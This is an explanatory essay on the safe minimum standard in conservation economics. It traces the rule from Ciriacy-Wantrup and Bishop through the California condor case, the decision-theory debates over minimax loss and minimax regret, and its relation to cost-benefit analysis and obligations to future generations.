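# The safe minimum standard: avoiding irreversible losses unless the cost is intolerable

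## What is the safe minimum standard, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The safe minimum standard is a decision rule from conservation economics for renewable resources, such as wild species, soils and groundwater, that people can deplete past the point of recovery. Under the rule, a society keeps the resource above the level at which its loss may become irreversible, unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large. Economists also use the name for the protected level itself, or for the practices that maintain it. The agricultural economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup set out the idea in *Resource Conservation: Economics and Policies* (1952), and Richard Bishop gave the rule its usual wording in 1978.

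The safe minimum standard was meant to deal with irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species. Nobody can predict what a lost species would have been worth to people a century later. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, traced this uncertainty partly to society and partly to nature. What counts as a resource changes with wants, technology and institutions. The bison once gave the Plains Indians food, shelter and clothing, but by the 1970s Americans valued it mainly for its looks, its history and its use in breeding beef cattle. Much of nature was also still unknown. Bishop cited an estimate of 10 million species and subspecies, about 8.5 million of them undiscovered. Researchers had screened only about 2 percent of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Some American states had even paid bounties for horseshoe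 crabs, which interested medical researchers as a means of detecting bacterial toxins.

Most species may never prove useful in this way, and Bishop granted that the condor might be one of them. But no one can tell in advance which species will prove valuable, so every extinction carries some chance of a large loss. He thought it a mistake to rush to find a present cash value to justify saving each threatened animal.

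### Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard

Ciriacy-Wantrup came to the problem through farm management, which he studied in Germany, where he was born in 1906. German teachers of the subject treated soil conservation as part of running a farm well. He grew disaffected with Nazi Germany and joined the University of California in 1938, according to Vaughn (1997) in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*. His plainest account of the standard is a circular for farmers, drawn from his book while it was in press.

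Ciriacy-Wantrup's circular *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951) begins with how renewable resources respond to use. Cutting timber this year affects how much grows next year, whereas nothing people do today changes tomorrow's sunlight. A depleted flow can usually build up again, as when a rancher reseeds an overgrazed range. But some resources have a "danger zone", and if the flow falls below it, people can restore the resource only at great cost or, as with the passenger pigeon, not at all. In his book, he called this the "critical zone".

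Ciriacy-Wantrup meant that a loss is economically irreversible when undoing it would cost too much given present technology, wants and institutions, even if a biologist could say how to undo it. The point at which a loss becomes irreversible can therefore move. His own example was soil that farmers had abandoned as too expensive to restore and then brought back into cultivation when crop prices rose. *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) reconstructs the book's argument and shows that as a stock shrinks, recovery becomes unaffordable before it becomes impossible. The paper draws the critical zone as a band just above the point where recovery becomes unaffordable. The standard requires staying above the whole band because nobody knows exactly where that point lies. Biologists alone cannot locate the zone, since what a society can afford to reverse depends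 partly on what it values.

Ciriacy-Wantrup took his notion of uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. When a coin is tossed, the mechanism of chance is known, so anyone can work out the odds. Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes have no known probabilities. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, stress that this kind of uncertainty motivated the standard. Without probabilities, a planner cannot calculate which policy will bring the greatest net benefit over time.

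In the circular's example, a sensible farmer turns down the plan with the highest likely profit if a bad guess about prices would bankrupt him, and prefers one he can adjust as he learns more. A nation that irreversibly depletes a resource loses that ability to adjust. Ciriacy-Wantrup therefore made staying out of the critical zone the minimum goal of conservation policy. Once a country had secured that minimum, it could pursue further gains step by step.

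Physical conditions vary too much from place to place for the standard to be a single number, so he proposed to state it either as a result or as a set of practices. For soil, the result might be that no gullies form, or that erosion stays within a set number of cubic feet per acre per year, and the practices might be terracing and contour cultivation. For groundwater he suggested a maximum rate of pumping, and for forests a certain number of seed trees left on each acre. A planner also had to show that no other combination of practices would keep the resource out of the critical zone more cheaply, so that society met the standard "with minimum total social costs".

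Ciriacy-Wantrup justified those costs by comparing two quantities that he did not measure. He expected the cost to be moderate, at least relative to what countries already spent on defense and preventing epidemics. Large areas of American farmland, forest and range already met or exceeded the standard, so he thought it would not interfere with most private enterprises. Bishop added that preventing a species' extinction requires only a remnant population. Ciriacy-Wantrup did attach two conditions: the threat had to come from people rather than natural processes, and protection had to begin before the situation became desperate.

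He put the possible loss much higher. Each irreversible depletion leaves a society fewer ways to adapt later, and he believed that this narrowing of options had pushed both species and civilizations into specialization, stagnation and death.

This is the weaker half of the comparison. The parallel between species and civilizations doesn't indicate how much losing one bird or one valley might cost, and at least one later estimate of the cost of extinction was low. Bishop and Scott discuss work by the economists Simpson and Craft, who in 1996 valued species as sources of new drugs. They estimated the value of one additional species at about $33,000, and the loss of a quarter of all species at $111 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of projected gross world product. Bishop and Scott object that drugs are only one use of living things, and that the estimate assumes one drug can readily replace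 another. These fair objections show that a very large loss remains possible, which is all the standard strictly requires, but they don't show that it is likely.

### Bishop's exception

It is unclear how firm Ciriacy-Wantrup meant the standard to be. In the book he wrote that it should be realized "under all conditions", which seems to leave no room for exceptions. The circular's wording is a little softer, making the standard something to be "striven for" under all conditions.

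Ciriacy-Wantrup also compared the standard to insurance. In *The "New" Competition for Land and Some Implications for Public Policy* (1964), he applied it to California's best irrigable farmland, which housing and freeways were covering with concrete. All the urban growth in the Santa Clara Valley since 1947 would have fitted into 26 square miles, but builders had scattered it so widely that every square mile of the 200-square-mile valley had a subdivision in it. He treated the extra cost of building on the foothills instead as an insurance premium, and weighed it against the greatest possible loss, which was the output of the state's irrigated farming. He compared their orders of magnitude without giving a dollar figure for either. His conclusion also depended on water. If supplies ran short and farms had to give up water to the cities anyway, he thought policy should aim at an orderly conversion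 of the land. The insurance comparison already implied an exception to the standard, because the premium might be too high.

Bishop included an exception for cost in the rule itself. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) called for avoiding extinction "unless the social costs are unacceptably large". He had explained his reasoning in a paper the year before. Ciriacy-Wantrup had drawn on minimax loss, the strategy of choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Bishop found this strategy too cautious as a guide to public choices, because people risk disaster when safety costs too much. For example, a homeowner will usually buy fire insurance at a modest premium but may go without at an exorbitant one. Bishop treated the limit on acceptable costs as a question of fairness between generations, namely how much people now alive should give up to spare later generations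 an uncertain but potentially large loss.

The new wording gave officials a rule they could apply, and most later writers adopted it. Ciriacy-Wantrup's planner had to find the critical zone and the cheapest way to stay out of it, but Bishop's must also decide how much cost is too much, which becomes the hard part of the decision. Seidl and Tisdell complain that much of the later literature stopped considering the critical zone, and they doubt that economic valuation can give the words "unacceptably large" a definite meaning. The cost exception has become so familiar that Vaughn includes it in his account of Ciriacy-Wantrup's own standard.

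### The California condor

Bishop applied the rule to the California condor, a large vulture. About 50 birds remained when he wrote. Settlers had shot condors for generations, and farms and towns had taken over much of the open country where the birds fed. The last major nesting area, in southern California, also looked promising for oil and gas, and Bishop judged that drilling there would almost certainly wipe out the species.

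His calculation starts with the benefits of development that society would forgo, meaning the value of the oil, water and land after paying the cost of developing them. He put these at about $3 million a year, most of it from oil. Saving the condor would also bring some benefits that economists can measure, such as recreation in undisturbed country and the chance of seeing the bird. Bishop counted these net of the cost of conservation work, such as putting out food for the condors, and subtracted the result:

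social cost of the standard = development benefits forgone − measurable net benefits of preservation

Bishop never estimated the second term. He thought the first was probably too high, because it assumed that oil would stay at around $10 a barrel. If the price rose, oil left in the ground would gain value and waiting would cost less. He concluded that the social cost was "clearly less than $3 million per year". This holds only if the second term is positive. He had already deducted the cost of conservation work from that term, so an expensive rescue could make it negative and push the total above $3 million.

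Bishop noted that the sum came to perhaps 1 percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He considered whether the cost was too high to be "inherently a social decision", and thought the economist's part was to estimate the cost and help people see it in perspective. The gum comparison is of limited use, because the cost of saving almost any single species will seem trivial beside a whole nation's spending. A commentator on an earlier paper had asked Bishop about the cumulative cost of saving them all. He replied that the condor was unusual in living on top of potential oil fields and that most species should cost far less to protect, but he left the total to future research.

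Bishop also feared that the condor might already have crossed its critical zone. By 1982 only 23 birds survived, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery*, and by 1987 the agency and its partners had taken every remaining wild condor into captivity to breed. Releases began in 1992. The agency's *2025 California Condor Population Status* (2026) lists 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 wild and 215 captive. BenitoLink, a local news outlet, reported a 2026 count of 596.

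The condor population fell far below the 50 birds of Bishop's day and has since grown, but it does not yet sustain itself. In 2025, 22 free-flying condors died and only 16 chicks fledged in the wild, so that year's growth came from releasing 46 captive birds. Lead poisoning has caused half of the wild deaths since 1992 whose cause is known. The decline was biologically reversible, but whether it was economically reversible depends on how long someone is willing to keep paying for the recovery.

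The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures Fiscal Year 2022* (2026) lists $942,551 in spending on the condor across three entries, all of it federal. The true cost is higher because that figure excludes land purchases and private spending, and the agency warns that its reports may be incomplete. The figure is also not comparable to Bishop's $3 million, which was in 1970s dollars and was mostly the value of oil left in the ground. Part of the cost is now shifting to private donors. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Peregrine Fund, a conservation group that breeds and releases condors, warned of a significant cut in federal funding for core field operations from 2026.

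### A goal, whatever the means

Some economists have resisted the standard because they take it for command-and-control regulation, in which the government dictates what people do or which technology they use. Such rules tend to cost more than taxes or tradable permits and give firms less reason to innovate. Bishop and Scott blame the confusion on the word "standard", which in pollution policy often means a required technology. The safe minimum standard sets a target but leaves open how to reach it, much like a ceiling on a continent's total sulfur dioxide emissions. Bishop and Scott suggest that "safe minimum state" would have been a better name.

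Ciriacy-Wantrup kept the choice of conservation practice separate from the means of getting landowners to adopt it. This distinction is easy to miss because he proposed to state the standard as practices such as terracing, and because governments often protect species through prohibitions, as in the US Endangered Species Act. A government might require terracing by law or pay for it, or a bank might make it a condition of a farm loan. He counted taxes, credit and tenancy law among the "indirect tools" of policy, because they work through a landowner's own costs and returns, and zoning and regulation among the direct ones.

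He opposed the usual combination of zoning and tax relief for California's farmland. Farmers themselves tended to want the zoning repealed once developers' offers became attractive. He preferred that the state acquire permanent conservation easements, through voluntary sale or, where necessary, compulsory purchase. These easements take away the right to build on the land but leave the farmer in possession.

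## Does decision theory justify the rule?

Decision theory gives the safe minimum standard some support, but each argument offered so far depends on conditions that often do not hold for endangered species. Ciriacy-Wantrup took the idea of minimax loss from game theory. He called the standard a "conceptual relative" of the solution to a two-person game against nature, in which a cautious player minimizes the worst possible loss. Minimax loss requires no probabilities, so it suited a rule meant for Knightian uncertainty.

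Bishop thought this strategy too cautious and showed how extravagant it could be. Suppose that losing the condor could cost society at most $300 million, and that saving it would certainly cost $299,999,999. Under strict minimax loss, society should save the condor, however unlikely the $300 million loss is, because the worst possible loss is then one dollar smaller. Bishop and Scott add that the strategy assumes an opponent who wants to do as much harm as possible, and that nature is not one.

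Minimax loss also assumes that the planner knows the loss from each option in every possible future, and is missing only the probabilities. Bishop thought this unrealistic for species, but he expected low protection costs to resolve both this problem and the complaint that the rule is too cautious. The less it costs to protect a species, the weaker that complaint is, and the surer a planner can be that protection minimizes the worst loss.

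In *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, Palmini (1999) defended the standard using minimax regret rather than minimax loss. This defense is sometimes credited to Bishop, who had helped to show eight years earlier that minimax loss can favor extinction.

### Two games with opposite answers

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, compared two equally plausible ways of describing the decision as a game. The decision is whether to preserve a wild species that could supply the cure for a disease or to allow a development project that would wipe the species out. B is the cost of preserving the species, mainly the development benefits forgone, and L is the loss from the disease if nobody can cure it. The values used below, B = 3 and L = 10, are illustrative.

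In the insurance game, planners know that the species holds the cure, but they don't know whether the disease will ever strike. The loss from preserving the species is 3 either way. The loss from developing is 0 if the disease never strikes and 10 if it does. Preserving has the smaller worst-case loss, so minimax loss favors it.

In the lottery game, the disease is certain to strike, but planners don't know whether the species holds a cure. If it does, preserving the species brings a loss of 3. If it doesn't, preserving brings a loss of 13, because society gives up the development and still suffers the disease. Developing brings a loss of 10 either way. The worst loss is now 13 from preserving and 10 from developing, so minimax loss favors developing.

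In the lottery game, minimax loss would favor developing even if protection cost a single dollar, because L + B is always more than L. Low costs therefore cannot settle the matter here, contrary to Bishop's hope. Nor can they when planners are unsure about both the disease and the cure, which is closer to their usual position, because the worst outcome of preserving is still to pay for protection and then face an incurable disease. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard, though intuitively appealing, "cannot be motivated by game theory".

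### Minimizing regret

Palmini kept the games but changed the decision rule to minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it does than the best option for that state.

If the disease strikes in the insurance game, preserving would have been the better choice, so developing carries a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. If it never strikes, preserving carries a regret of 3, the development benefits given up for nothing. The lottery game produces the same regrets:

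| Game and outcome | Loss if preserved | Loss if developed | Regret if preserved | Regret if developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: disease strikes | 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Insurance: no disease | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lottery: species holds a cure | 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Lottery: species holds no cure | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

In both games, the largest regret is 3 for preserving and 7 for developing, so minimax regret favors preserving. In general, the largest regret is B for preserving and L − B for developing, so minimax regret favors preserving when L > 2B. The same condition holds if planners are unsure about both the disease and the cure. This fits Palmini's view of the two games as parts of one larger game against nature.

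The table also shows why the games agree. The last row is the second row with 10 added to both losses, because in the lottery game society suffers the disease whatever the planner does. A loss that no choice can prevent seems a poor reason to prefer one choice over another, but it determines the choice under minimax loss. It cancels out when regret is calculated. One of the mathematician John Milnor's conditions for a good decision rule is that adding the same amount to every option's result in one state should not change the ranking. Palmini calls this condition bonus invariance and counts its violation against minimax loss.

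Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same problem in British energy planning. If a planner used minimax loss to decide how much generating capacity to build, the answer would depend heavily on the cost of building hydrogen infrastructure, even though that cost has nothing to do with generating capacity.

If the cost of preserving rises to B = 6, the largest regrets in both games become 6 for preserving and 4 for developing, so minimax regret switches from preserving to developing. Minimax loss would still favor preserving in the insurance game at any cost below 10. Minimax regret limits the acceptable cost to half the possible loss, which gives Bishop's intolerable-cost clause a formal counterpart. In his $300 million example, a planner following minimax regret would pay up to $150 million to save the condor. Palmini likewise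 concluded that the standard depends on the development benefits forgone and is not absolute, though he thought it still shifted the burden of argument from preservationists to developers.

This resembles Bishop's clause only in part, because Bishop treated the limit as a question of fairness between generations. The figure of one-half comes from calculating regret and would be the same if everyone affected were alive today. A year after Palmini, Seidl and Tisdell judged that game theory had not given the standard a satisfying theoretical foundation.

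### Estimates, scenarios and extra options

A planner who uses minimax regret needs no probabilities but still has to estimate B and L. If Bishop's ceiling of $3 million a year for the condor is right, society should preserve the bird as long as its extinction could cost more than $6 million a year. Simpson and Craft's estimate can't show whether the loss could be that large, because it covers a typical species, whereas L is the loss if this particular species turns out to matter.

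When the evidence is weak, an honest estimate of L may be a wide range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that analysts who make only credible assumptions will usually end up with bounds, and he criticizes the exact predictions common in policy analysis as "incredible certitude". Minimax regret can be applied with bounds, but the result depends only on the upper bound of L. If L lies between 5 and 50 and B is 3, the largest regret from developing is 50 − 3 = 47. Disputes about L then become disputes about the worst loss that anyone should take seriously, and a planner can nearly always reach the answer "preserve" by imagining a worse catastrophe.

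Anderson and Zachary make a similar criticism of minimax rules in general. Planners adopt them to avoid assigning arbitrary probabilities, but the result often depends on very few scenarios, and the choice of those scenarios may be just as arbitrary.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision, a weakness decision theorists have known about since the 1950s. Suppose that, in the insurance game with B = 3, a developer proposes a larger project. It would earn 5 more than ordinary development if the disease never strikes but lose 12 if it does, perhaps because the project would help to spread the disease. The largest regret from preserving is now 8, because society could have gained 5 but instead paid 3. The largest regret is 7 for ordinary development and 9 for the larger project. The planner therefore switches from preserving to ordinary development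 solely because someone proposed a project that the planner rejects.

Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses among their projects. They also note that minimax regret can lead to circular rankings, in which a planner comparing two options at a time prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Minimax loss doesn't have this problem with added options. Each rule violates at least one of Milnor's conditions, though, and he showed that no rule could satisfy them all. Later theorists derived minimax regret from sets of axioms, but only by weakening the requirement about added options. In a simple choice between protecting one habitat and approving one project, minimax regret seems the better rule, since it ignores losses that nobody can prevent. Its sensitivity to added options becomes a serious problem when developers can submit as many versions of a project as they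 like.

### Judging by the extremes

In the two games, a planner who treated the two outcomes as equally likely and chose the smaller average loss would also arrive at the condition L > 2B. Many economists recommend assuming equal odds when nobody has reason to think one outcome more likely than another, which is called the principle of insufficient reason. Bishop and Scott reject this principle, using the example of a proposed dam that would cool the river downstream. Below a certain temperature, a rare fish there could no longer spawn. Nobody can predict whether the water would get that cold, or whether silt from the dam would create new spawning grounds in warmer water farther down.

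An analyst who lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, and treats them as equally likely gives extinction a probability of one-half. Another analyst splits survival into two outcomes, one where the water stays warm enough and one where the fish finds the new spawning grounds. Treating all three outcomes as equally likely, the second analyst gives extinction a probability of one-third, although the facts are the same. Minimax regret avoids this problem because splitting an outcome in two does not change the largest regret.

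Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz took a more general approach in 1972. They proposed four axioms for rational choice when there are no grounds for singling out any state of the world. From these they proved that a rational decision-maker would consider only the best and worst outcomes of each option. Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, applied this result to cases where a policymaker hears conflicting forecasts and has no grounds for trusting one over another. Under the axioms, the policymaker would focus on the extremes of the range, whereas the usual practice is to plan for the middle. Woodward and Bishop used William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate to apply the idea to global warming policy, and linked it to the safe minimum standard.

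This answers the charge that minimax loss is irrational, but it doesn't favor caution over optimism. A planner who looks only at the best outcome of each option also satisfies the axioms, and would develop in the insurance game. The axioms don't support Palmini's argument either, because minimax regret compares options state by state and so uses more than each option's best and worst outcomes. They do permit minimax loss, but that rule favors extinction in the lottery game. A practical worry is that if only the extremes count, one very pessimistic expert on a panel can determine the policy.

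Sometimes planners know a little more and can say that a probability lies within some range. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, among others, worked out rules for this situation, under which the planner judges each option by its worst average loss across the range. Bishop and Scott count these rules as support for caution, but the planner's choice can still differ between the two games. Suppose B = 3, L = 10, and the chance of the species proving useful is between 20 and 40 percent. In the insurance game, the worst average loss is 4 from developing and 3 from preserving, so the planner preserves. In the lottery game, it is 10 from developing and 11 from preserving, so the planner develops. With a range of 40 to 60 percent, the planner preserves in both games.

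### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

All these rules require a complete list of possible outcomes. Bishop and Scott think that planners rarely have one when they make decisions about species. They call this position "nescience", in which the planner knows that surprises can happen. At one time, nobody could have foreseen that the Pacific yew would yield the cancer drug taxol, or that a mold would yield penicillin.

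Even foreseeable outcomes are hard to value. If a plant might hold a cure for some cancer, its worth depends on when someone develops the drug, how common the cancer is by then, what other treatments exist and how much people can afford to pay. Probabilities don't help much either, because the probabilities of the known outcomes must add up to one minus the chance of an unforeseen outcome, which nobody knows.

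Bishop and Scott accept that nescience undermines minimax loss as well. They don't think planners should let the worst consequence anyone can imagine dominate every choice. They turn instead to the economist Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which starts from the observation that people rely on simplified models because they can't fully analyze complex problems. Simon wanted to explain how people in organizations make decisions, while Bishop and Scott ask how people ought to make them. They suggest the safe minimum standard as a rule of thumb. Markets and ordinary economic analysis would guide routine choices, and the standard would apply when a choice threatened a species' survival.

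They suggest this but say that a full theory needs more research. Limited knowledge is a good reason to use some simple rule, but a fixed annual conservation budget would also be simple. The better argument for the standard under nescience is that preserving a species usually leaves more room to correct a mistake. Bishop noted that oil left under the condor's nesting grounds would still be there if a later generation wanted it, so the cost of preservation was that of waiting. Waiting can be expensive, though, and society doesn't recover the income it gives up in the meantime.

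### A case from ordinary economics

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it maximizes social welfare, and critics objected that nobody had derived the standard from that goal. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, looked for the conditions under which the standard maximizes welfare. By their account, Smith and Krutilla (1979), in *Endangered Species, Irreversibilities, and Uncertainty* (a comment on Bishop's article), and Ready and Bishop had between them already found several plausible cases in which letting a species die out was clearly better.

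They return to Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone in their model. A resource's condition changes over time as people use it, and a "risk threshold" separates safe conditions from risky ones. A catastrophe is impossible on the safe side, but past the threshold it can strike at any moment and becomes likelier the further the resource moves. Crossing does no damage in itself, and a planner can still turn back before the catastrophe, which happens only once and is irreversible. One of their examples is acid rain, where the risk of large-scale die-offs rises rapidly once the pH of the water falls below 4.5.

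The planner chooses how heavily to use the resource over time to maximize expected discounted welfare. Under the safe minimum standard, the planner can increase use up to the threshold but not beyond it. Going slightly past the threshold allows a little more use but brings some chance of catastrophe. Stopping at the threshold is best when the expected damage outweighs the gain from that extra use.

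Margolis and Nævdal found that a planner can often check this with limited information. The planner only needs lower bounds on how serious the catastrophe would be and on how quickly the risk grows beyond the threshold. If crossing the threshold isn't worthwhile even at the lowest plausible values, the exact values aren't needed. This is an advantage over minimax regret, where the answer depends on the highest loss worth considering, because people can't raise a lower bound just by imagining something worse. Margolis and Nævdal also derived conditions under which a planner can dismiss the standard outright.

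They reach these results by dropping part of the original problem. Catastrophes in their model arrive at random, at a rate the planner can at least bound, so the uncertainty is no longer fully Knightian. They also think scientists can feasibly identify a level at which the probability of catastrophe is zero. This may be reasonable for a lake's acidity, but it is doubtful for a rare animal because, as Bishop and Scott point out, a species' long-run survival is never certain.

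Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can strengthen or weaken the case for caution. The economist Diekert cites Mitra and Roy (2006), in which this uncertainty may lead to a safe minimum standard, and Brozović and Schlenker (2011), in which it may lead to less precaution. The outcome depends on how the cost of controlling the resource's use compares with the reduction in risk.

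## How does the rule differ from cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle?

Cost-benefit analysis can account for most of the concerns behind the safe minimum standard, which is the strongest reason for doing without the rule. An analyst discounts a project's expected benefits and costs to the present, then subtracts the costs from the benefits. If extinction might cause a large loss, the analyst can include it, weighted by its probability. Surveys can also give a rough estimate of existence value, the value people may place on a species they will never see or use. If people dislike risk, the analyst can add an option value, roughly what they would pay above the expected benefit to keep the species available.

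The analyst can also include quasi-option value, the value of delaying an irreversible step when better information may arrive later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this idea in 1974. Suppose a project worth $6 million would wipe out a plant that has a 25 percent chance of being worth $20 million. Preserving the plant for good has an expected value of $5 million, so an analyst who compares only building now with preserving for good would approve the project.

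Now suppose that ten years of research would reveal what the plant is worth, and that the project would still be worth $4 million after the delay. Society could then keep the plant if it proved valuable and go ahead with the project if it didn't. Waiting is worth 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = $8 million. Without the research, the best choice after ten years would be to keep the plant, which has an expected value of $5 million. The quasi-option value is the $3 million added by the chance to learn. If the plant had only a 5 percent chance of being valuable, waiting would be worth $4.8 million, and the analyst would approve the project at once.

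### Giving preservation the benefit of the doubt

In the 1970s John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher developed a form of cost-benefit analysis that tends to favor preservation. One of their cases was a proposed hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the border between Oregon and Idaho. They calculated how large the benefits of preservation would have to be in the first year to outweigh the dam, and then considered whether the real benefits were likely to be that large. They did not try to estimate the full value of leaving the canyon alone. They expected the dam's advantage to shrink as other ways of generating power improved, and the value of wild places to grow as people became richer and such places became scarcer.

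These trends can make a large difference. Suppose a project yields $3 million a year, Bishop's ceiling for the condor, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If annual benefits stay constant, preservation must also yield $3 million a year to match the project. If the project's benefits shrink by 2 percent a year, they are worth 3 / (0.05 + 0.02), or about $43 million today. If the benefits of preservation also grow by 3 percent a year, they need to start at only 43 × (0.05 − 0.03), or about $0.9 million a year. If they grow by 1 percent, they need to start at about $1.7 million.

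Like Krutilla and Fisher, Bishop calculated what society would give up to protect the condor and left people to judge whether the species was worth it. But Krutilla and Fisher would still approve a project if the benefits of preservation were probably smaller than that sacrifice, whereas Bishop would protect the species unless the cost was intolerable.

When protection is cheap, the safe minimum standard and cost-benefit analysis will usually agree. Bishop and Scott repeat Bishop's point that the lower the cost, the more likely the benefits are to exceed it. Ciriacy-Wantrup said the standard was often the most practical approximation of the social optimum. The two approaches diverge when protection is expensive and nobody can supply numbers like the 25 percent and $20 million in the plant example.

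### What species are worth to drug research

Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, tried to supply such numbers for the use of wild species in drug research. They modeled patients as spread evenly around a circle, each at the position of the drug that would suit them best. New drugs land at random points, and patients weigh how well nearby drugs suit them against the price. As the circle fills up, most patients already have a suitable drug nearby, so one more adds little.

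Assuming 10 million species and a 3 percent discount rate, Simpson and Craft put the present value of the industry's future profits, before research costs, at about $4 trillion. One additional species was then worth at most $170,000, and subtracting research costs gave their figure of $33,000. The $111 billion loss from a quarter of all species dying out was about 0.4 percent of one year's world product. The 0.01 percent that Bishop and Scott quote comes from converting the loss into an annual amount.

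Simpson and Craft compared the value of species to drug research with the cost of stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions, then estimated at 0.8 to 2.2 percent of world product. That value was about a hundred times too small to justify the expense by itself, but it might justify protecting some cheap land. Across 18 regions rich in threatened species, their estimates of the value of an additional hectare ranged from $29 in California's main botanical region to $2,888 in western Ecuador. They stressed that biodiversity also matters for other reasons.

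The $33,000 figure is very sensitive to the ratio of research costs to profits. Simpson and Craft estimated research costs at about $1.5 trillion and treated this as a third of the $4 trillion. Their rounded figures give three-eighths, which would halve the value of a species to about $17,000. If research costs were a quarter of profits, the $33,000 would double.

The estimate also leaves out services such as the work of soil organisms in farming, and it depends on how easily one drug can replace another. Simpson and Craft had noted that aspirin doesn't cure AIDS but helps with some of its symptoms. Bishop and Scott replied that the availability of aspirin had not stopped anyone from looking for AIDS drugs. Simpson and Craft saw "some merit" in the charge that they had assumed their conclusion, because every new drug in their model competes with existing ones. In 1999 they tried another model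 that doesn't require close substitutes, and concluded that a species' value "remains both model-dependent and parameter specific".

Comparing the loss with world product can also mislead. Bishop and Scott point out that AIDS barely affects world product, yet several countries spend heavily on fighting it. Discounting also shrinks distant losses. At 3 percent a year, a dollar lost a century from now counts as about five cents today.

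Goeschl and Swanson (2002) later changed the question in *The social value of biodiversity for R and D* by modeling industries such as drugs and plant breeding as facing recurring problems of resistance. A drug that works today may fail once the disease adapts, so researchers keep needing new leads.

Simpson and Craft give a good reason not to justify the standard by the value of undiscovered drugs. But a full cost-benefit analysis of extinction would need similar estimates for every other service a species might provide, and even the estimate for drugs depends on the model used.

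### A flag, a constraint or a limit

Supporters of the standard disagree about how it should fit with cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the best available estimate puts the benefits of saving a species at $2 million a year and the cost at $3 million.

Rolfe (1995), whom Bishop and Scott quote, thought the standard's main role might be "to flag the preservation issues that are worthy of more detailed attention". Crowards (1998) similarly saw it as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis. On this reading, officials would study the case more closely and, if the cost-benefit figures still favoured doing so, let the species go extinct. Seidl and Tisdell object that this returns the decision to cost-benefit analysis, which Ciriacy-Wantrup thought could not handle uncertainty.

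Alan Randall and Michael Farmer would use the standard as a constraint and allow ordinary trade-offs within it. They object to calculations that count giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef as a gain. In the example with the $1 million shortfall, society would still save the species, and could relax the constraint only through an "extraordinary decision process". Bishop and Scott call this a "soft constraint". An analyst can calculate the price of protection as the difference in value between the best plan that protects the species and the best plan that doesn't.

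Norton and Toman (1997), in *Sustainability*, proposed a "two-tiered" system along these lines, which later writers describe in conflicting ways. Bishop and Scott place everyday choices on the first tier and potentially irreversible ones on the second. Seidl and Tisdell place the standard on the first tier and the methods for meeting it on the second. Toman (1998), in *Sustainable Decisionmaking*, gives an account closer to Seidl and Tisdell's, in which decision-makers first settle which criteria suit an issue and then use them to evaluate it. Cost-benefit analysis may be nearly enough for a small, short-lived harm, but for a large and lasting one decision-makers also need to consider the physical limits of ecosystems and what is fair to later generations.

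The philosopher Bryan Norton had earlier suggested sorting the issues on a chart, with harms placed by their severity and by how easily people could reverse them (Norton 1992, in *Sustainability, Human Welfare, and Ecosystem Health*). If the present generation fills every waste dump, its descendants may have to wash diapers instead of throwing them away, which is a reversible inconvenience. Warming too rapid for civilization to survive would be an irreversible catastrophe. Norton described obligations near the catastrophic corner of the chart as "non-negotiable". But he suggested using the safe minimum standard there, and it applies only if "the costs are bearable", so these obligations are still negotiable, although the cost limit may be high.

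The chart also doesn't show where ordinary trade-offs should stop. Toman used a similar chart in *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability* (Resources for the Future, 1992) and left society to draw the line. He expected ecologists who worry about irreversibility to reserve a large area for protection, and economists who discount the future heavily to reserve little or none.

Seidl and Tisdell think society should set the limit through public debate, with economists advising on the cheapest way to stay within it. They draw on Perrings and Pearce (1994), who studied environmental damage that jumps at a threshold. In such cases, maximizing net benefits can push economic activity right up to the threshold. Perrings and Pearce concluded that choosing a margin of safety is "essentially an ethical judgement". This follows only if nobody knows the odds of crossing the threshold, because an analyst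 who knew them could calculate a margin that maximized expected benefits. Seidl and Tisdell admit that public debate may not produce agreement, and that in practice the final choice is often imposed on some people.

Bishop's wording best fits reading the standard as a constraint. If it were a flag, it would add little to a careful cost-benefit analysis, and a fixed social limit would leave no obvious place for his exception for intolerable costs.

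### What the present owes the future

Fairness to later generations is the main reason for accepting the $1 million shortfall. People alive today receive most of the gains from development, while later generations bear most of the uncertainty about how much harm extinction will do. Many economists reply that economic growth will make those generations richer and better able to cope. Bishop and Scott answer that gross domestic product overstates progress, because it leaves out environmental damage and counts spending on pollution cleanup as output. Nobody knows how long growth will last, either.

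They model this responsibility on American trust law. A trustee manages property for other people, and courts expect more caution from a trustee than from someone trading with their own money. In 1950 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a trustee's primary duty is to preserve the trust's assets. By analogy, a generation that sees itself as a trustee of the Earth would prioritize conserving what it holds over maximizing growth.

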